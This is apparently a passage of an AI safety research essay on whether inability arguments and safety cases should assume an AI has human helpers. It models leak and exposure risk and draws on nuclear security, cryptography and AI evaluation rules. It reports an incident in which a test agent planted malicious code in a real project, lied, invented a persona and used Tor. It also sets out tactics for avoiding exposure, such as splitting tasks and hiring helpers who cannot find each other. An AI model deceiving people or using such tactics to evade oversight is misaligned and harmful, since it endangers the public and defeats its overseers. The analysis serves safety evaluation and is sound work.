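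The researchers made replication easier by telling the models to do it, giving them suitable tools and choosing machines with deliberate security flaws. Independent experts told Live Science that moving such large files (about 119 gigabytes for one copy in the study) through a monitored company network would probably attract attention, and that the largest models need too much computing power for replication to be practical. They were more worried about criminals using AI to automate ordinary attacks.

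Even so, the study shows that a plan is not always a single chain, because an AI can get a computer either by hacking one or by having an ally rent one. Suppose the hacking works with probability h, the ally succeeds with probability r, and the two are independent. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − h)(1 − r)

If r is 0.9, an AI that can hack a machine 33% of the time gets a machine 93% of the time, and an AI that can hack one 81% of the time gets one 98% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because the study's rates cover the whole replication process on weak machines. But it suggests that a large difference between two models working alone could nearly disappear once each has somebody willing to rent a server.

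### Assisted evaluation

In self-replication tests, the AI normally works alone. An assisted evaluation lets it ask a person for help and records how much it needs. The idea comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

The five levels differ in what the user does. At level 1, the user is an operator who does the planning and calls on the agent when necessary. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At level 3, the user is a consultant who gives advice while the agent takes the lead. At level 4, the user only approves important actions or supplies things like passwords. At level 5, the user is an observer who can only watch the agent or switch it off.

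In an assisted evaluation, the evaluator first chooses a success rate, T, that the agent has to reach on a set of tasks. The agent tries the tasks alone, and if it reaches T, it is at level 5. If it falls short, the user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches T. The user, who may be a person or another AI, records the help given, and the evaluator uses the record to assign a level. Because it can take five rounds to place an agent at level 1, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down from there.

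Feng and colleagues intend this as a measure of autonomy, so an agent that needs more help counts as less autonomous. Needing more help should not also count as a sign of safety. In their example, a level 5 agent can generate revenue on its own and a level 4 agent cannot. A safety policy might rate the level 4 agent as safer, but if it needs only a simple approval from its user, the risks are similar. Likewise, a model that needs a passport holder's help is safe only where no passport holder will help it.

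Feng and colleagues stress that low autonomy can be a design choice rather than an inability, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. An inability argument has to hold with such restrictions removed. Before drawing conclusions from an agent's requests for help, evaluators would therefore need to train or instruct it to ask only when it cannot proceed alone.

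Feng and colleagues also suggest that evidence of a level 3 agent's behaviour could strengthen a safety case, because the agent will consult its user before acting in high-stakes situations. This works if the user is honest and paying attention, but a user allied with the agent will tell it to go ahead. They also recognise that a misaligned agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

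The method would suit inability arguments well with some changes. T would have to be much lower than in an ordinary test of usefulness. If an evaluator set T at 50%, the AI in the invented example would fail even with allies, although its plan would succeed 47% of the time. With T at 1%, the AI would fail alone but pass with paid workers.

The evaluator would also have to control what kind of help the AI receives. The record should separate ordinary labour from knowing help and show the helper's skills, the hours worked, and who did the planning. If the agent succeeds only at level 1, where the user plans everything, the test has mostly measured what a person can do with a tool, and the result belongs in a misuse assessment. If it succeeds at level 3 or 4, the AI is in charge and the person is helping it, the case that tests of the AI alone leave out.

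## Whether human helpers make an AI easier to catch

An AI that works with people has to tell each of them something, and any of them might back out, call the police or make a mistake that attracts attention. Defenders of the no-help assumption can therefore argue that helpers hinder an AI more than they help it, so a test that leaves them out misses little. Critics can reply that unwitting helpers have nothing to report, such as a courier who knows only that he collected a parcel. The answer depends mostly on how many people the plan needs and how much each of them knows.

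### A simple model of exposure

Suppose that n people help with a plan, and that each of them independently exposes it with probability q, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody exposes it is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one person does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance that each helper exposes the plan | 10 helpers | 50 helpers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% |

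If q is 5%, a plan with 50 helpers will almost certainly be exposed. But exposure has to be extremely likely before helpers do the AI more harm than good. In the invented plan from the previous section, paid workers raised the chance of success from 0.3% to 9.7%. Even if exposure always stops the plan and an AI working alone is never caught, the workers still improve the AI's chances unless the chance of exposure is above about 97%. With q at 5%, reaching that level would take nearly 70 workers. If helpers did more harm than good, a sensible AI would do without them and still have a 0.3% chance of success.

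A developer mainly wants to know whether the risk is acceptable, and exposure can affect that judgment sooner. If the limit is a 1% chance of success, a plan that needs 45 such workers would fall just below it, but a plan that needs only ten would still succeed 5.8% of the time.

### Why allies and workers differ

People who refuse to help an AI may be a greater danger to it than those who agree. Allies know the whole plan and could reveal all of it, but they want it to succeed, whereas people who refuse have heard about the plan and have no loyalty to it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, cites research on accounting fraud that makes the similar point that someone the conspirators approached may report them.

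Suppose an AI needs three human allies and one in ten people it asks agrees to help. It has to ask about 30 people, and if each of the 27 who refuse has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 99.8%. An AI that waits for volunteers avoids most of this risk.

An unwitting worker is less dangerous to the AI because, to expose the plan, he has to become suspicious, decide to report it, and know enough for the report to lead somebody to the plan. If the chances of these are 10%, 20% and 25%, q is 0.5%. The critics are right that most workers have little to report, but an odd delivery address may be enough for an investigator who already has other clues.

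Dividing a plan into smaller tasks lowers each worker's chance of exposing it (q) but raises the number of workers (n). Ten workers with a q of 5% have a 40% chance of exposing the plan, whereas 50 workers with a q of 0.5% have a 22% chance, so the division helps the AI here. If the smaller tasks had only halved q, to 2.5%, the chance of exposure would have risen to 72%.

### When helpers behave alike

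The model assumes that helpers act independently, which is doubtful for allies from the same online community. Suppose the AI is equally likely to have found a loyal group, whose members never expose the plan, or a nervous one, whose members each have a 10% chance of exposing it. The average q is still 5%, but 50 helpers now expose the plan only about half the time, instead of the 92% expected if they were independent. If all the helpers always made the same choice, the figure would be 5% regardless of their number. A developer who treats helpers as independent may therefore badly overestimate the protection they provide.

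Contact between helpers can also make exposure more likely. If one worker posts a screenshot of a strange job on a forum, others may recognise it and compare what they were asked to do. This raises q for all of them. An AI could reduce the risk by hiring people who cannot find each other.

### How long conspiracies stay secret

The values of q so far are invented. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how quickly real secrets leak, in order to show that a huge conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out long ago. If N people keep a secret and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, his formula for the chance of exposure within t years is

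L = 1 − e^(−t × φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The expression for φ is the simple model applied to one year. Grimes treats φ as a yearly rate of exposure, and the exponential adds up the risk over time. He estimated p from three scandals, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out.

| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
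|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, about 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% risk of exposure. Fifty people keeping a secret for one year would have a 0.02% risk at the lowest rate and a 1.2% risk at the highest. These figures suggest that a small group of helpers is unlikely to give an AI away. Grimes suggests that conspiracies stay secret mainly because few people are involved. He also says that only people with adequate knowledge of the deception count towards N, so unwitting workers add no risk in his model.

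However, the rates may be far too low for small groups. Grimes deliberately used the headcounts of whole institutions, which divides each leak among many people who probably knew nothing. For example, only 28 agents did the FBI's hair analysis, but Grimes used a headcount of 500. Using 28 instead would raise the rate to about 0.44% per person per year, and the chance that a group of 50 is exposed within a year would rise from 1.2% to 18%.

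There is also a bias in the other direction, because all three secrets came out. If 100 plots of 500 people each run for six years and only one is exposed, the chance of exposure is about 1%. Someone who knows only about the exposed plot and uses Grimes's method will put that chance at 50% or more, and will estimate a leak rate roughly 70 times too high. Grimes accepts that his sample may be biased, but thinks his other, cautious choices outweigh this. Hagen objects that nobody can check, because nobody can count the conspiracies that were never discovered.

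Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their work openly in scientific journals, which is unusual for a secret plot. He also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. They worked at or for the institutions and came across the wrongdoing there. This suggests that an evaluator should count bystanders, such as a landlord or a bank clerk, as well as helpers among the people who might expose an AI's plan.

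The paper also contained a mathematical error. Three days after publication, a reader pointed out in a comment on the journal's website (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*) that the formula fails when the group shrinks over time. It gave curves on which the chance that a secret had already come out went down, as if dead patients could come back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced t × φ with an integral that adds up the changing risk:

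L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

This left his results for groups of constant size unchanged. Another commenter complained that three cases were too few to estimate a general leak rate, especially when one rate was more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none, which is fair, but they are a weak basis for a safety case. Even in the corrected formula, φ can never exceed 1, so the chance of exposure in the first year can't be higher than 63%, however many people know the secret. This limit hardly matters for 50 helpers, but it makes the formula understate the risk for very large groups.

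### The student and the malicious update

In July 2026, a stranger caught an AI trying to deceive a software developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a simulated computer network. It had given them internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

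In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into myNetwork, a real open-source program. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the agent mistakenly believed this would give it control of a target in the exercise. It submitted the code from an account with an invented name. Sinan Can Demir, a student looking for projects for his portfolio, found the malware and posted a warning. The agent denied the accusation, altered the code and created a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer, to say that the update was clean. According to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, excerpted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes so that the second account would look independent.

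Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* (2026). He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude about it and stood by his warning. The program's maintainer then rejected the update for security reasons.

This shows that people can catch a capable AI even when it lies persistently and invents a witness, but it is weak evidence of how often they would. A single catch could happen even if people caught only 5% of such attempts. AISI says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. The case is less vulnerable to the bias in Grimes's sample, because AISI searched the records of all 122 runs and found no resulting real-world harm. However, AISI was still auditing older evaluations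 for behaviour it might have missed.

Also, neither man was a helper. Demir was a bystander, and the agent was trying to deceive the maintainer. Maintainers are supposed to check other people's code, and anyone could read this code. A courier, by contrast, usually has no reason to open a parcel and would get into trouble if he did.

Demir's warning also didn't stop the agent, which considered taking on a new identity and trying again. He thought he had caught a human hacker and could not have known that a government laboratory could shut the agent down. AISI found out because its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of that alert.

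### Refusing is not the same as reporting

If a gig worker turns down a suspicious job without telling anyone, the AI loses little, because it can ask the next person. On a hiring site it may not notice, since people who dislike a listing can scroll past it. The median of 29 applicants per listing on RentAHuman therefore doesn't show how many people were put off, let alone how many would have complained. The lamp experiment in Cairo is little help here, because although its workers had instructions to refuse illegal or dangerous requests, the lamp job wasn't suspicious.

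Evaluators could measure this by paying workers to do harmless tasks that look suspicious, and counting refusals separately from reports to the site or the police. They would need many workers, because even if none of 300 reported anything, the 95% upper limit on q would be about 1%, and at that rate 50 workers would still expose a plan 39% of the time. The result would apply only to similar tasks, since a worker who photographs a building without objecting might call the police about a box of chemicals.

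### Acting on a warning in time

A plan can succeed even if somebody exposes it. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need secrecy only until the conspirators have got what they want. Suppose a plan takes 30 days, a helper who exposes it is equally likely to do so on any of them, and the authorities need 10 days to respond. Only exposures in the first 20 days can stop it. With ten helpers and a q of 5%, there is a 40% chance that somebody exposes the plan, but only a 29% chance that somebody does so in time to stop it. If the plan takes a weekend and the response takes a week, the chance of stopping it is zero.

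The response also depends on where the AI is running. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers within minutes of a credible report. If an ally is running a copy on a rented server, somebody has to find the server and persuade its owner to switch it off, and the ally may have rented another.

The risk of exposure therefore best supports the assumption that no humans will help when a plan needs dozens of people who know its purpose, the AI has to approach them itself, and the work takes months on servers that the developer controls. It gives much less support when a single volunteer and a few couriers could carry out the plan in a weekend. A developer that relies on exposure should state in its safety case how many people the plan would need, who would receive a warning, and how quickly they could shut the AI down.

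## Worst case or credible case in other safety fields

People who guard nuclear plants or design ciphers also have to decide how much help to assume an adversary has. They can prepare for the worst case, in which the adversary has every advantage, or for a credible case, in which it has only those it might realistically have. Fields with long experience have made different choices, but none of those discussed here simply assumes that the adversary works alone.

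### The attackers a nuclear plant must defeat

Nuclear regulators specify which attackers a plant's security must be able to defeat, because no power company can defend a reactor against an army, but preparing only for a lone burglar would be negligent. This specification is called a design basis threat. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has had such threats in its rules since 1979 and expects plants to defend against them "with high assurance".

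The current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may strike from several directions, and have "knowledgeable inside assistance". Plants have to prepare for both passive help from an insider, such as giving information, and active help, such as disabling alarms or joining the attack. The rule lists an internal threat separately, so plants also need to consider insiders when there is no outside assault. It does not state how many attackers or insiders to expect.

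The threat used to be milder, but it still included an insider. In the 1990s, according to Nuclear Engineering International, it consisted of three attackers and one passive insider, who could tell them about the plant but not take part in the assault.

The rule applies whether or not anyone suspects an employee at a particular plant. The NRC's *Threat Assessment* calls its sabotage threat "a reasonable hypothetical threat". An AI evaluator who followed this precedent would assume the AI has at least one human helper, without first showing that a particular person would help it.

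### What makes a threat credible

The IAEA, the international agency for nuclear energy, advises governments on how to write a design basis threat. Officials gather intelligence, identify adversaries who might cause unacceptable harm and describe what they could do. The agency's list of factors to consider includes the adversaries' funding, how many people support them, any insiders they might exploit and any local sympathisers.

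Officials should describe an adversary with "a credible combination that could realistically occur together", rather than just combine the most extreme traits of different adversaries. By this standard, an evaluator could not assume that an AI has a single ally who is a billionaire, a virologist and the developer's head of security, even though people of each kind exist.

However, the IAEA wants officials to consider credible abilities even if no adversary has yet demonstrated them. It also urges caution about excluding a highly capable adversary only because the adversary seems to lack a motive, and asks officials to document their reasons for every exclusion.

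Officials also should not exclude an adversary because a plant's existing security would defeat it, since the operator might later remove that security. Similarly, an inability claim that leaves out human allies because the developer's monitoring would probably catch them relies on control of the AI, and it may fail if the monitoring changes.

### Insiders who know and insiders who don't

The IAEA's guide to insider threats sorts insiders by what they know and what they are willing to do. Its categories correspond roughly to the kinds of people who might help an AI.

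| Type of insider | What the insider does | Nearest equivalent for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Helps without realising it, for example by clicking a malicious link | A paid worker, or an employee the AI has deceived |
| Passive | Knowingly gives information but does nothing else | A cautious ally |
| Active, non-violent | Uses stealth or deceit, for example to open doors or disable alarms | An ally who lends the AI his access |
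| Active, violent | Is also willing to use force | An ally who is prepared to hurt people |

The IAEA expects passive and non-violent insiders to stop if they are likely to be identified. An evaluator could usefully refine the ally assumption in the same way, by including allies who will pass on documents for months but disappear once the police start asking questions.

Groups of insiders are harder to plan for. A site with 500 employees has about 125,000 possible pairs and 20.7 million groups of three, and the members of each group may have different access and knowledge. The IAEA suggests that evaluators could test the measures that make collusion difficult, such as giving each person access to only part of the site, instead of covering these combinations with scenarios.

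Leaving out collusion would be risky, because insiders regularly conspire in thefts outside the nuclear industry, as Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* notes. It also says that after sabotage at a Belgian plant, investigators found that a man cleared to enter the plant's vital areas had left almost two years earlier to fight for the Islamic State. He had nothing to do with the sabotage, but his case shows that screening can miss someone with extreme views.

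### Beyond the operator's duty

A credible case leaves out some stronger adversaries, so someone else has to deal with them. The IAEA advises each government to set a level of threat above which the state, rather than the plant's operator, has the main responsibility. The operator may still have to assist.

Where to draw this line depends partly on cost. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the US regulator extended its design basis threat, the sabotage a plant must be able to defend against, to cover attacks by land, water and the internet, but not by air. A plant can therefore meet the requirement without being safe from every attack, and the public has to rely on other protections for the rest.

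### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers make a worst-case assumption about what the attacker knows. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key, the secret setting that the sender and receiver share.

Under this principle, designers don't have to estimate who might leak the design. An army may never find out that a clerk has sold the manual or that the enemy has captured a machine. If the cipher's security depends only on the key, the army can change the key after a suspected leak, which is much cheaper than replacing the whole system.

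However, cryptographers don't assume that Kerckhoffs's attacker has every advantage. No cipher protects a message from somebody who has the key, and most modern ciphers also assume that the attacker's computing power is limited. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every key of 128 bits, a common length. Cryptographers assume the worst about what the attacker knows of a cipher's design because they can easily protect against it, but they assume limits on the attacker's other resources.

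An AI evaluator could similarly distinguish between what an AI's helpers know and how many helpers it has. It is reasonable to assume that the helpers know how the developer's safeguards and tests work, since employees talk and companies publish much of this themselves. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't support assuming a thousand helpers, because people are a resource, more like computing power than knowledge of the design.

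### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, grade attackers by their resources. When evaluators find a possible attack, they give it points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. An attack with 10 to 13 points requires "enhanced-basic" attack potential, one with 14 to 19 requires "moderate", and one with 20 to 24 requires "high". The product has to resist attackers up to a chosen grade, but it may still be vulnerable to stronger ones.

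The table shows scores for an invented attack that requires confidential design documents. The last column extends the standard's method to an attacker who gets these documents from an ally at the manufacturer, with no effort of his own.

| What the attack requires | Points without an ally | Points with an ally |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a month's work | 4 | 4 |
| One expert | 6 | 6 |
| Sensitive design information | 7 | 0 |
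| Easy access to the product | 1 | 1 |
| Standard equipment | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **11** |

If the product only has to resist enhanced-basic attackers, it passes when the attack scores 18 and fails when the attack scores 11. The product is the same in both cases, and a single ally accounts for the difference in score. Reporting how many allies an AI needs to succeed would grade AI systems in a similar way.

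### Which considerations carry over to AI

The size of the possible harm is one reason to assume a stronger adversary. The IAEA recommends considering a design basis threat wherever a malicious act could have severe consequences. This supports caution about AI catastrophes but not the assumption of unlimited helpers, since nuclear regulators plan for a credible adversary even when the consequences could be severe.

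How cautious a developer should be also depends on what the precautions cost. Suppose a catastrophe would do $500 billion of damage, roughly the scale that OpenAI counts as severe harm. Extra safeguards that cost $100 million would be worthwhile if they lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.02 percentage points. Withholding the model at a cost of $20 billion would have to lower that chance by more than four percentage points. So a developer could reasonably improve monitoring to prepare for a fairly unlikely group of allies, but demand stronger evidence before withholding the model. Testing the model with allies costs much less than either measure, so cost is not a good reason to skip the test.

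The adversary is harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear plants. Governments have intelligence services and records of past attacks, but the evidence on people who would help an AI do serious harm consists of one disputed lawsuit. The IAEA treats too much uncertainty as a reason to consider a design basis threat even where the possible consequences are smaller. It also allows officials to include threats they have little or no intelligence about. The lack of evidence about people who would help an AI is therefore a reason to include some of them rather than none.

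The comparison is weakest on who is responsible for whatever the credible case leaves out. Police and banks may stop some of an AI's helpers, but they can't prepare for a particular plan if the developer has left it out of the credible case and told nobody. If an AI developer borrows the nuclear approach without a similar division of duties, it limits its own responsibility and nobody takes on the rest.

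### An adversary that changes between assessments

The NRC reviews the threat environment every year. Attackers can acquire new weapons between reviews, but the plant's operator doesn't make them stronger. AI developers improve the adversary themselves, by training new models and giving existing ones better tools.

The assumption about helpers affects how soon an assessment goes out of date. In the invented plan from the section on thresholds, the risk exceeds 1% once the AI can break into the network about 8% of the time with paid workers, or 1.7% with allies. Suppose it can do so 1% of the time when evaluators test it, and this rate doubles every four months. The AI would cross the limit after about a year with paid workers, but only three months with allies. A yearly review would therefore be barely adequate if the AI has paid workers, and much too slow if it has allies.

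A developer could leave more room for error instead of testing more often. The IAEA suggests that governments may design new plants to withstand stronger attackers than they currently expect, because upgrading a working plant can be expensive. In the same way, a developer might assume three allies when one seems realistic. But extra allies are a poor substitute for a margin on the AI's own skills. If the AI becomes good at a step that ordinary helpers cannot do, such as hacking, the original test result provides little assurance, however many helpers the test included.

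### What the EU code requires

The most detailed official guidance on this question is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers of the most advanced models can choose to follow as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter requires developers to write "appropriate" risk scenarios for each serious risk, including loss of control. It lets them decide how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, and doesn't require them to assume the worst possible actor.

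The testing rules mostly describe a credible case. Developers have to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the misusers in their scenarios could, and test it with the tools and software they expect it to have in use. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says the chapter is about "a range of foreseeable harms".

The European Commission is much more specific about security. The adversaries that developers must protect their models against include an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. Developers must also consider insiders, who can be people or AI models. This list of adversaries resembles a design basis threat, but it is meant for protecting the model from theft and sabotage, and it doesn't specify who might help a model once it has escaped.

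The chapter's list of risk sources that developers should consider includes how many people might misuse a model and how capable and motivated they are. Its examples of what a model might have access to are tools, computing power and physical systems. They don't include people willing to help it. The list is not exhaustive, so a developer can add such people, but the wording doesn't clearly require it.

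Two provisions make the code more cautious than a simple credible case. Developers must include a safety margin that allows for possible improvements in the model after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out its full abilities. They must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their argument that the risk is acceptable would fail. A developer that assumes no human help could reasonably list people starting to help the model as one of these conditions.

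Developers must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if the risks change materially. The code itself may change more slowly. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the code regularly, for instance every two years. They also warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development and working out what it means for the office. Nuclear regulators can rely on intelligence services for this kind of information.

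### Standards that are too hard or too easy to meet

A worst-case standard may have little effect if companies can't meet it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives companies less than a 20% chance of making a high-assurance safety case if AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work arrives within four years. Such a case is a thorough, auditable argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. As an example, he suggests capping that risk at 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

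One obstacle is protecting the company's models from the most capable governments. Another is the risk of scheming, which Greenblatt says he might still put at about 3% even if the evidence looked very favourable. The company would then need further evidence to reduce that risk about twelvefold. He doubts that companies would stop if they failed, because their competitors would carry on, and he thinks a relatively responsible company probably shouldn't stop. He therefore prefers research that could produce clear evidence of danger to tests that would only be useful in a safety case.

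His argument is about AI far too capable for most inability claims to hold, and it doesn't depend on human helpers. It is still a reasonable warning against making the ally assumption so demanding that every developer fails and releases its model anyway. But it isn't a reason to leave allies out, because a finding that a model can carry out a dangerous plan with two ordinary helpers is the kind of evidence of danger he wants.

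Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases as AI researchers have tended to write them. They argue that engineers in older industries collect evidence about risks throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers concentrate on justifying a release once the model exists. They warn that this can lead to "paper safety", where a document only confirms a decision the company has already made.

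A credible-case standard is particularly vulnerable to self-interest because someone has to decide what counts as credible. If a model is safe without human help but dangerous with it, a company that wants to release the model has an incentive to call such help far-fetched. In the nuclear system, operators can comment on costs, but a government authority makes the final decision about the threat. Under the EU code, the developer both writes the scenarios and judges whether the risk is acceptable.

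The code provides some outside scrutiny. Developers must report their reasoning to the AI Office and normally must let independent evaluators test the model, although they can go ahead without evaluators if an early search finds nobody suitable. The evaluators would be a better check if they or a regulator also decided how many human helpers to assume, before anyone knew how many the model needed.

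## Whether any inability argument survives once helpers are allowed

Developers already make inability arguments that involve people, such as the claim that a model could not help a novice build a weapon. Allowing for helpers therefore limits which inability arguments can work, but doesn't rule them all out.

### A template with an attacker in it

*Safety case template for frontier AI* sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. A developer first lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone without technical expertise uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

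The claim that the AI "cannot uplift" this person means that it can't bring him up to the level of the next kind of attacker, a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Evaluators first need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 30%. If non-experts with the AI solve 25%, the claim holds. But a cautious developer might set the limit at 20%, in case real attackers have better tools or training data than the evaluators, and 25% would then be too high for the claim to hold.

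Evaluators can let people work with the AI through a chat window, or let the AI attempt the exercises as an agent, alone or with hints. The template recommends considering both, since an attacker with some skill could do better by building an agent than by chatting.

The person in this example gives the orders, but an evaluator could put the AI in charge and keep the same tasks and skill levels. Two weaknesses would remain. First, developers have to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI that can't enable basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That is doubtful, because an expert can spot an AI's mistakes and use the rest of its advice, so an AI that is useless to a novice may still be valuable to an expert. Second, comparing skill levels misses scale. An AI that lets one novice run a thousand attacks at his old skill level may make him far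 more dangerous without making him an apprentice. The template leaves this problem to later research.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Evidence about people and AI working together is scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported a human uplift trial for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's trial used groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to write a plan.

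Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

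Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

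This does not prove that the models could not help, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. An inability argument depends on the largest effect that the data allow, and the 95% interval for the main result extends to a rate of about 17%, which is 2.6 times the internet group's.

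The trial also left out human help. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants didn't have to acquire either. Participants were in charge throughout and the AI advised them, so the trial provides little evidence about an AI that directs people.

The study's most important limitation is the age of its models. They dated from mid-2025, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arriving only in the study's last weeks. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, the kind of error later models might not make. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

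Results on computer-based tasks were very different, even with models from the same period. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A person who uses the AI badly can therefore lower the score, so an evaluator should test the AI both alone and with people, and count the better result.

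### No helper could make the harm possible

The most ambitious inability argument is that the AI cannot cause the harm alone, and that no person or group, however able, could cause it with the AI. An evaluator who could show this would not need to estimate who might help.

For most catastrophes, the second premise is false for every AI, because a helper who could cause the harm alone could also cause it when paired with any AI, even a chess program.

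The argument is stronger when the harm is something the AI itself would have to achieve, such as outwitting every attempt to shut it down. A brilliant helper could hide a spam filter on a secret server for years, but the helper would be doing the outwitting. If he replaced the spam filter with a more capable AI, the claim would be about a different system. The absolute argument is therefore sound for some very limited systems, though few people worry about those. It is hard to see how anyone could establish it for a general-purpose model, because no test could include every possible helper and everything he might do to improve the model's performance.

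### A step beyond both the AI and its helpers

A bottleneck argument needs only one step that nobody available can do. It has four premises:

1. Every practical route to the harm includes this step.
2. The AI cannot do it.
3. No plausible helper can do it.
4. The AI and a plausible helper cannot do it together.

If all four are true, help with the other steps makes no difference, as in the invented plan where nobody could break into the network. The test also takes fairly few resources, because evaluators can give the AI to the most skilled helpers the claim allows and have them attempt only this step, or a safe proxy for it.

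Anthropic relies on a similar argument for its most capable publicly known model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In the model's *System Card* (2026), published in September, Anthropic accepts that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic says the model couldn't give similar help with novel weapons, where the limit is rare expert talent that the model can't functionally replace. It holds this judgement "with some uncertainty". In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* report had called the same judgement about the previous model, Mythos 5, much less clear than for earlier models. The report also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

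An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that Anthropic is probably right but finds the evidence limited. The expert tests may have involved fewer than ten people, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, the model had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50, while the human experts could spend two to three hours on the task. The reviewers estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources, so the model might have done better with a larger budget. Anthropic had also not disclosed any outside check of this finding, although it had given outside testers access for other risks.

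A developer could fix most of these problems by hiring more experts, giving the model more computing power and letting outsiders examine the results. The premises about helpers are harder to secure. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold had focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and it now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that makes a team of ordinary experts much more effective could reach the threshold under the first wording and miss it under the second.

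The fourth premise is easy to overlook. A chemist might be unable to come up with a new compound, and an AI might suggest a hundred without knowing which would work. Each fails alone, but the chemist may be able to pick out the one good suggestion. Testing the AI and the chemist separately would miss this, so the test has to have them attempt the step together.

The step should also require a skill rather than an object. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* points out that access to laboratories and sensitive materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one. A helper who works in a laboratory could remove that barrier in an afternoon, but could not acquire ten years of specialist experience that quickly.

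### Failure with a stated amount of help

Sometimes no single step is out of reach, but the whole plan is too much for the AI and a few people. A bounded-help argument covers this case:

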